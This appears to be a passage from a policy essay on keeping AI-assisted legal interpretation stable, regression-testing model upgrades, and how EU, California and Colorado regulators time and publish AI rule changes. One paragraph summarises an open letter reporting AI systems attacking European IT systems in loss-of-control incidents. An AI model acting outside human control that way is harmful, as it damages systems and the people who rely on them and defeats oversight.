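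That consistency can hide disagreement about what a word means. A company that asks three lawyers about "significant" and gets a two-to-one answer learns that the word is contested. If it asks several models, it may get the majority view every time and conclude that there is no other. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) names this problem, and its examples include judges who asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of words such as "landscaping". *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of contracts, offers a counter-argument. It tested interpretations against terms that real parties had written and found that the surrounding text was enough to recover what the parties meant. Settling on one reading is fine in such cases, where there is a right answer, but riskier where lawmakers left a word open on purpose.

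The larger difference is that ten analysts change their minds on different days and argue about it, so some keep applying the old reading and colleagues hear about the disagreement. A new model version applies any change in reading to every case at once. But software can be tested quickly and easily on the same 200 cases every month, whereas an analyst would remember them and not give fresh answers.

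### Keeping the reading in place

A company can ask its supplier for a fixed, dated version of the model and store its own prompt and documents the same way, so that they change only when someone changes them. This closes most of the five routes, but only for a while, because suppliers retire versions and the company has to update its legal sources whenever the law changes. Even a model with a fixed version name may start to behave differently. In one small test in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function passed every check with the model Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. The paper suggests that the supplier's systems may have changed, though a single failure could also be chance.

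Going back to the old model version after a bad upgrade can introduce new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared how well model versions judged whether search results were relevant. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older version's correct judgments, and moving back lost 21.8% of the newer version's.

Taking the interpretation out of the model is more durable. The company can keep a log of interpretations next to its obligation register. An entry might read: "Retraining on new applications counts as significant if it changes the ranking of more than one in twenty test applicants. Decided by the head of legal, 14 January 2028. Review when the Commission publishes guidance." The assistant then applies the entry and cites it. The threshold is still a choice, like the programmer's 10%, but the company knows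 who made it and can change it.

A log covers only the questions somebody has thought of. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that models are bad at spotting the unclear cases they would need to pass on to the lawyer. When a rule's wording changed but its meaning did not, they contradicted their own earlier labels of what a machine could check. The company should therefore choose the lawyer's cases by a plain rule of its own, such as "every update that involves retraining".

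One named person should also approve each change to the model, the prompt, the index or the stored law. Goldman Sachs introduced this kind of sign-off for its trade reports. Colorado's experience shows that approval adds little when the approver hasn't seen what the change does to real cases, so the approver needs before-and-after results.

### Rerunning old cases

Those results come from a stored set of test cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt, the search ranking or the underlying documents change. There seems to be no quicker substitute for running the tests. A "negative flip" is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports in its title that no single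 warning sign predicts these flips.

How many cases does a company need? Suppose that a change affects a share *s* of all cases, and that the company tests *n* cases picked at random. Each test case has a chance of 1 − s of being unaffected, so the chance that all of them are unaffected is (1 − s)^n. The chance of catching the change is the rest:

```
chance of catching the change = 1 − (1 − s)^n
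```

In the example, 12 of 600 updates lost their "significant" label, so s is 2%.

| Share of cases affected | 50 test cases | 100 test cases | 200 test cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 87% |
| 2% | 64% | 87% | 98% |
| 5% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Fifty cases would miss the shift more than a third of the time, and 200 would almost always catch it.

The company can do better by choosing its test cases. All 12 lost updates were among the 30 that the old version had flagged, so the new version no longer flags 40% of that group. Testing ten random cases from the group would reveal the change more than 99% of the time. Those cases can't show whether the new version has started flagging updates that the old one let through, so a sensible test set would include both flagged and unflagged updates, and add new kinds as the product changes.

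The formula assumes that an answer changes only when the assistant's reading of the rule changes. If the assistant gives a different answer to 3% of cases at random, a test of 200 cases will show about six changes even after an upgrade that left its reading the same. To account for this, the company can run each case many times on both versions and compare how often each label comes up, as Xu and Wu did. With 200 cases and 20 runs on each version, that takes 8,000 short requests.

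The stored answers also have to be right. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tested models on contracts, points out that a model that repeats the same mistake scores well for consistency. Colorado's rule on cancer patients would have passed any test that only compared this month's answers with last month's. Someone who knows the law has to write or check the stored answers and revise them when the law changes.

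When the test finds a change, a person still has to decide whether the old or the new reading is better. Then they can tell the people it affects. A notice such as "since 1 March we no longer treat retraining as a significant change" gives a customer or a regulator something to object to, whereas "we have updated our AI model" doesn't explain how the reading has changed.

Australian tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous decisions while Robodebt was running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. For objections to help, an organisation needs someone who reviews the successful ones together and has the authority to switch the system off.

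## How should regulators change AI rules?

A company that changes how its software applies a rule should do so deliberately, record the reason and tell the people affected. A regulator that changes the rule itself should do the same, because thousands of organisations may have planned around the old version. In 2026, critics complained both that AI rules changed too often and that the rules could not keep up with the technology. Both complaints can be right, because a rule's definitions, numbers and start dates do not all need to change at the same speed.

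### How quickly should rules change?

Speed matters most when a new kind of system appears. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so Parliament and the Council had to add one during the negotiations.

In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups and researchers argue that the latest models acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities in 2026 and that AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. They mainly want the Commission to use the rules it already has, by following its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market.

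Lawmakers can also write rules that stay current without amendment. Providers of image generators need "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to avoid falling under the "nudification" ban. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. A filter that is good enough in 2027 may therefore fall short in 2029, even though the wording is the same. The drawback is that somebody has to decide what the state of the art is, and a company may learn the answer only when a regulator disagrees with its judgment.

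#### What uncertainty costs companies

People who want stable rules point out that companies make investments based on current rules. *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) tracked uncertainty about policy by counting newspaper articles that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and policy together. When the count rose, companies in policy-sensitive industries such as defence and health care invested less and employed fewer people. A rise as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 came before a fall of about 6% in US investment. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since a recession both raises the count and lowers investment.

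Kira Fabrizio's *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (2013) is closer to what happened in Colorado. It studies US states that required electricity suppliers to buy some renewable power. Companies invested less in new plants in states that had earlier passed and then repealed a law restructuring the electricity industry. Those states had shown that they might reverse a policy, and their renewable power requirements worked less well.

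Uncertainty does not always make companies wait. Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009) found that German power companies went ahead with some investments despite doubts about the EU's emissions trading rules, partly to secure resources they would need later. All of these studies measure investment rather than decisions to start compliance work, and none covers AI rules. But they suggest that if a legislature repeals a law just before it applies, companies may wait longer to prepare for the next deadline it sets.

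#### What delay costs everyone else

Delay also harms the people a rule protects. Suppose an employer's software wrongly rejects 50 applicants a month, and the checks that the AI Act requires would catch half of these errors. The EU postponed the duties for such systems by 16 months, so 400 applicants to this hypothetical employer would lose a chance at a job.

The European Parliament and Council wrote that companies needed help with compliance "without reducing the level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights. The rules may maintain that level once they apply, but protection will be lower during the 16-month delay.

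Defenders of the postponement reply that a duty protects nobody if companies do not know how to meet it. This is a good argument for delaying requirements such as accuracy and cybersecurity, where companies were waiting for technical standards. It is weak for Article 26(11), which requires employers to tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, because employers don't need a technical standard to send that notice. Lawmakers postponed this duty with everything else, but they could have delayed only the duties that depended on missing standards.

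#### Who controls guidance

The Commission can change its guidance without a vote in Parliament or the Council. This makes it easier to correct misunderstandings, but guidance can also determine who has duties under the AI Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model includes no numerical threshold. In an April 2025 consultation paper, the Commission suggested that a model should usually count if its training took more than 10^22 arithmetic operations. It raised the figure to 10^23 in its final guidelines that July. A tenfold difference can determine whether the rules apply to a small developer.

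In the Commission's defence, it consulted before settling on the figure, and a court can ignore that figure. Without guidance, each company would have picked its own in private. The Commission could sensibly use guidance to explain how to meet a duty, and a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block, to set a threshold that determines who has the duty.

### Computing thresholds

Computing thresholds are a good test of these arguments because the technology moves quickly and changing a threshold takes only a short amendment. Lawmakers use the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's training as a rough sign of what the model can do. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and California's, in a 2025 law known as SB 53, is 10^26.

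| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of passing the figure | The Commission presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider can argue that it does not | The model counts as a "frontier model" and its maker as a "frontier developer" |
| A powerful model below the figure | The Commission can still designate it | Outside the definition |
| Who can change the figure | The Commission, by delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature, by passing a new law |

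In California, the Department of Technology recommends to the legislature each year whether and how to update the definitions (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). If the department recommends a new figure on that day, lawmakers could pass a bill before their session ends in September. The new law would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028, or sooner if two thirds of each house agree that it is urgent.

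#### Is 10^26 already out of date?

Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Better algorithms let developers build more capable models without more computing, so a strong new model can fall below California's threshold.

A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Its maker may still be a frontier developer in California, because training one model above the state's threshold is enough. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for each new frontier model, so it would not require one for this model. The law includes operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so whether a model qualifies can depend on how its operations are counted.

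The problem gets worse as training becomes more efficient. The table shows how long it takes, at three assumed rates of progress, before developers can reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing power.

| Computing needed for the same ability falls each year by a factor of | Time until it falls to a tenth |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 40 months |
| 3 | 25 months |
| 6 | 15 months |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the earliest an ordinary amendment could apply is January 2028. At the middle rate, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in September 2025 would by then need only about a twelfth as many. That would put it below SB 53's threshold and just below the EU's.

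#### Up or down?

As AI training becomes more efficient, regulators have a reason to lower their computing thresholds. But companies also keep using more computing, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year, including some that are no longer remarkable. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models that it believed were over the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. If the European Commission lowered the threshold, the rules would cover more companies, many of them small. If it raised the threshold to keep the list short, it could miss efficient models that are more capable than larger ones.

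No single number solves this, so it matters a lot that the EU's threshold is only a starting point. The Commission can designate a model below it, using criteria such as the number of business users, and a provider above it can argue that its model is not that capable. California's law allows neither, so if its threshold is wrong, it covers the wrong models until lawmakers pass another law.

The EU's approach gives officials more power, and a developer below the computing threshold cannot be sure it will stay outside the rules. A 2024 California bill would similarly have let a state agency reset the threshold from 2027, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing among other things that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A compromise would let California's Department of Technology raise or lower the threshold by at most a factor of ten and give the legislature three months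 to object. Lawmakers would still decide whom the law covers, and routine adjustments would not have to wait for a bill.

Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, so they know early which duties to expect. This is a big advantage over testing what a model can do. But outsiders usually cannot see how a company trained its model, so regulators depend on the figures developers report. The signatories of the open letter want the EU to be able to verify these figures. Without that ability, moving the threshold may not achieve much.

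### A fixed date or a conditional one

Lawmakers also have to decide how to set a start date. Under the Commission's November 2025 proposal, the high-risk duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that companies had adequate support in the form of standards, common specifications or guidelines. If it never confirmed this, the duties would still have started on a set final date.

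| | Annex III uses, such as hiring | AI in regulated products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed start | 6 months after the Commission's decision | 12 months after the Commission's decision |
| Latest start under the proposal | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Start that lawmakers adopted | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament and the Council kept the latest dates and removed the possibility of an earlier start. For the Annex III uses, the Commission would have had to decide before 2 June 2027 to bring the start forward. Only one harmonised standard was ready in October 2026, so the Commission might well have missed that date, and job applicants probably lost a few months of protection at most.

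In return, companies got a fixed date. Under the proposal, a company planning in early 2027 would have faced a range of possible dates, with as little as six months' notice once the Commission decided. The decision could also have caused disputes, because "adequate" is as vague as "significant". Many companies that have to follow the standards also help to write them, so the proposal would have given them a reason to work slowly, though the latest possible date limited how much they could gain.

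Conditional dates make more sense when companies cannot comply with a duty until the authority supplies something that only it can provide, such as a database in which they must register. Because the authority controls the condition, only the authority can gain from delay, and it can be held accountable for that delay.

A fixed date is useful only if lawmakers stick to it, and last time they moved it nine days before the deadline. The Commission could help by promising to announce by 2 June 2027 whether it will propose any further delay. This would not bind Parliament or the Council, but neither can postpone the duties unless the Commission makes a proposal. Companies would then know at least six months ahead whether the date could change.

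A law's start date can also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. The Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, gives 1 January 2027 as the start date of the state's new AI law, with no condition. But Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* interprets the law as starting then only if the attorney general has finished the required rules. The two readings differ only if the rules are late, and a company would be unwise to count on a delay.

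### Grace periods

Some grace periods, such as the four extra months that existing systems got for marking AI-generated content, give everyone time to adapt. The grace period for high-risk systems in Article 111(2) lasts until a system's design changes significantly, and it has no end date unless public authorities use the system.

An open-ended grace period protects companies that built a product before they knew the rules, but it also rewards them for keeping old products. The US Clean Air Act set stricter limits for new power stations than for existing ones, and Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) estimated that this kind of regulation increased the average age of power companies' equipment by about three years, or a quarter. They did not find a significant increase in emissions, so the effect on the public was less clear.

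Software ages faster than a power station, and customers may demand new features, so few providers will be able to freeze a product for long. The greater danger is that a provider will put off a particular improvement. Suppose a test shows that a hiring tool underrates older applicants. Fixing this could mean retraining the model, which might count as a significant design change and end the provider's exemption. The provider would then have a reason to leave the fault alone.

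Lawmakers or the Commission could deal with this in two ways:

- **Excuse repairs.** The Commission could state in guidance that a change made only to reduce a risk does not end the grace period. Providers would have to keep evidence of the risk and of the change.
- **Set an end date.** Lawmakers already did this for systems used by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. The same date for everyone would give private providers more than two and a half years after the duties start.

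An end date is simpler because nobody has to judge what counts as a repair. But it requires an amending act, whereas the Commission could publish guidance on repairs this winter.

### Set dates for new rules

Companies can also plan more easily if new rules start on the same few days every year. The UK government has used "common commencement dates" since the 2000s. Domestic regulations that affect businesses normally start on 6 April or 1 October, and departments aimed to publish guidance at least twelve weeks earlier. This is a policy, not a law, so ministers can depart from it in an emergency.

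Congress wrote a stricter version into the Truth in Lending Act, which governs what lenders must tell borrowers. A regulation that changes the required disclosures takes effect on the first 1 October that is at least six months after its publication. A rule published on 1 April 2027 would take effect on 1 October 2027, but one published a day later would not take effect until 1 October 2028, almost 18 months after publication.

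Three other features of the provision would be useful for AI rules:

- It covers interpretations as well as regulations, so the regulator cannot avoid the wait by changing a disclosure through its reading of the old rule.
- The regulator can shorten the wait if it finds that this is necessary to comply with a court's findings or to prevent unfair or deceptive disclosures.
- A lender may follow the new rule early, so one that has already updated its forms does not have to keep using the old ones.

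Set dates for rule changes can delay improvements. If a regulator misses 1 April by a day, borrowers may go without a better disclosure for more than a year. Having two dates a year, as the British rule does, shortens the wait. An urgent ban, such as the EU's on "nudification" systems, should not wait for a set date.

Fixed start dates also need one authority to keep the workload reasonable. Four US states have rules starting around 1 January 2027, and nobody coordinated them, so a national company has to handle them all in the same month. States that want a common date would do better to agree on a common notice period as well.

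#### Saying what will not happen

Regulators can also help companies by announcing which rules they will not write for now, as the Commission did with about 115 detailed financial rules in October 2025. Banks could take all of them off their calendars at once.

But lawmakers had set legal deadlines for some of those rules, and until they amend or repeal the deadlines, a bank sees one timetable in the law and another in the Commission's letter. The Commission also decided on its own to delay rules that Parliament and the Council had asked for. It would be better for the Commission to propose the change to the deadlines on the same day as the announcement, so that Parliament and the Council could agree or refuse.

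### Colorado's promise of lenient enforcement

Most of these questions came up in a dispute over Colorado's rulemaking in autumn 2026. The attorney general's office published draft rules on 11 August and planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September. The revised draft is dated 6 October, so the public had 20 days instead of 33 to read it before the hearing on 26 October. The final rules were still to come, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, less than ten weeks after the hearing.

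Business groups from technology, banking and other industries objected to the tight timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, had already answered this complaint in the cover letter to the interim draft, saying his office would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and use "appropriate discretion" while organisations adapted.

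In September, the US Chamber of Commerce had asked for either a grace period or a statement of enforcement discretion (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*). It got the statement and was not satisfied. In the October submission, Crenshaw argues that such a promise binds nobody and does not define the violations it mentions. The Chamber has four requests, each a fallback for the one before:

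1. The duties in the rules should start at least twelve months after the final text.
2. Failing that, the rules should include a grace period before enforcement.
3. At the least, the duties should start in stages, with the most important first, such as human review of decisions.
4. If the office has no power to delay the start, it should say so publicly and write its enforcement policy into the rules.

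The Chamber is right about the promise. Weiser's second term ends in January 2027, so a successor who has promised nothing will do almost all of the early enforcement. But the promise matters less than the people arguing about it suggest. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) reports that until 2030, a company that breaks the law has 60 days to fix the problem before the state acts, unless the violation was intentional or repeated. That protection is in the statute, so a new attorney general has to respect it.

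A company could still get into trouble over the word "repeated." A lender whose letters leave out one required sentence might send 300 of them before anyone notices, which could count as one mistake or 300 violations. The Chamber wants the rules to say that only systemic or uncorrected problems count, and a short definition would probably give companies more certainty than the promise of restraint.

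The office still had much else to settle in October, including how a company shows that a tool did not "materially influence" a decision. The interim draft presumes that a tool's output did so if it concerns the person, the decision-maker looked at it and the decision agrees with it. The company can rebut this, for instance by showing that the reviewer independently considered substantial other information. The Chamber objects that the presumption applies even when a careful reviewer reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool. The draft also requires companies to name their sources of personal data, including data brokers, while the Chamber wants categories to be enough. Companies cannot finish their letters and supplier contracts until the office settles these questions.

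Consumer groups saw the same draft as too weak. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called it a positive step but said that companies could use several provisions to evade responsibility. In their July submission, *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), they argue that lawmakers had already eased the law considerably for businesses, so the office should read the remaining rights broadly. For example, they want the office to judge whether an outcome is "adverse" from the consumer's point of view and to list layoff rankings and places in advanced school courses among the decisions covered.

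These demands conflict more on content than on timing. A consumer group could accept a later start for some duties if the important ones started on time, and the Chamber's third request is already close to this. The short public notice and the explanation after a refusal are fairly simple to provide, and people cannot use their other rights without them. The office could start those two duties on 1 January and give companies until 1 October 2027 for details that depend on the final rules, such as naming every data source. The lending statute would set the same deadline for rules published in December.

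This assumes that the attorney general can choose a later date for the details. In its statement of the rules' legal basis, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) writes that the law requires him to make rules on disclosures after an adverse outcome and on consumers' rights, and allows him to make rules on the rest of the law. He has more freedom with the optional rules than with the two required sets, which he must adopt before January. The statute's duties take effect whatever he does, unless Davis Polk's reading is correct and he misses the deadline. If he delayed the rules by a year, companies would have to follow the law's general wording without the detail they had asked for.

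Small organisations have the most to gain from clear answers. Zweifel-Keegan points out that Colorado's law covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits. A charity that uses software to help decide who gets housing may therefore have to comply without legal staff of its own.

### How to publish a change

Even a well-timed change can go wrong if people cannot tell what is new. Regulators already use most of the methods that would help, but few regulators use all of them.

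Regulators should mark what each amendment changes. When the FCA amends its rulebook, it underlines new text and strikes through deleted text in the legal instrument. In the US House of Representatives, a rule dating from 1929 requires committees to show how a bill would change existing law. Nobody has to do this for an EU amending act, so readers depend on versions that law firms mark up. The Commission could publish an official comparison on the day an amendment appears. Like a consolidated text, it would have no legal force, but readers would not need to merge 43 amending instructions themselves.

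**Regulators should number each version of a rule and state its status.** In February 2025 the Commission published its guidelines on prohibited AI practices after approving a draft but before formally adopting it. A reader who downloaded the file could easily have mistaken it for the final version. A label such as "version 0.9, approved draft, 4 February 2025" would have made the status clear. Colorado's office numbers its rules well but is less consistent about dates. Its rulemaking page gives 1 July 2026 as the date the governor signed the state's chatbot safety law, while the statement of legal basis and Davis Polk both give 29 May. The difference is harmless here, but a company that counted a deadline from the signing date would get the wrong answer from an official source.

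**Regulators should give reasons that people can check.** Colorado publishes a statement of basis and purpose with its draft rules, and the EU explains its laws in recitals. The quality of these explanations varies. EU lawmakers explained what was wrong with the old definition of a "safety component", but when they weakened the AI literacy duty, they wrote that "data indicates" an extra burden on companies, without saying which data. A footnote citing the data would have let opponents of the change test the claim.

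Regulators should also publish at least a rough cost estimate with each draft rule. In Colorado, anyone can request a cost-benefit analysis of a proposed rule, but only within five days of its publication. That gives a small organisation very little time to find the rule, read it and work out what it might cost.

**Regulators should keep old guidance available.** An employer who relied on the Labor Department's 2006 letter on overtime needs to be able to find it years later and see when the department withdrew it. A replaced document should stay at its old address, with a notice at the top giving the date it was replaced and a link to the new version. In 2019 a US executive order told federal agencies to put all their guidance in searchable online databases and treated anything missing as withdrawn. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021. It let people know where to look, but a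 clerk who forgot to upload a file could cancel a policy by accident. Requiring the database without treating missing documents as withdrawn would be safer.

**Regulators should test forms before making them compulsory.** From 2 December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk AI will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights using the Commission's template. The Commission published a draft in November 2026, with an explanatory notice, and invited organisations to try it. Comments close on 15 January 2027, more than ten months before the duty starts. This order is much better than the one followed for the guidelines on high-risk categories.

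**The people affected should hear about changes too.** Most notices about a rule change go to companies. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay want companies to notify consumers when a system change affects them. A bank could do this in the same place as its first notice. This would also reveal some silent reinterpretations, if the bank itself notices them.

#### A notice that software can read

The last step is to publish the main facts of each change as data. The US Federal Register, where federal agencies publish their rules, already lets software retrieve fields such as a rule's publication date and effective date. AI regulators could offer something similar for every layer, from statutes to guidance. For the postponed high-risk duties, the notice might look like this:

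```
rule:              Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (AI Act)
changed by:        Regulation (EU) 2026/1744
provision:         Article 113, duties for Annex III uses
old start date:    2026-08-02
new start date:    2027-12-02
published:         2026-07-24
in force:          2026-07-27
reason:            late standards and national authorities (recital 2)
existing systems:  exempt if on the market before ...
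```

A company's software could compare this with the obligation register and alert the owner of each affected entry. Nobody would have to rely on a language model to work out the dates, and anyone could easily check a headline that gave the old deadline.

The last line is unfinished because lawmakers did not name a date in the new Article 111(2). An official completing the form before the vote would have had to pick one of several dates for Chapter III, and would probably have asked the drafters which one they meant.
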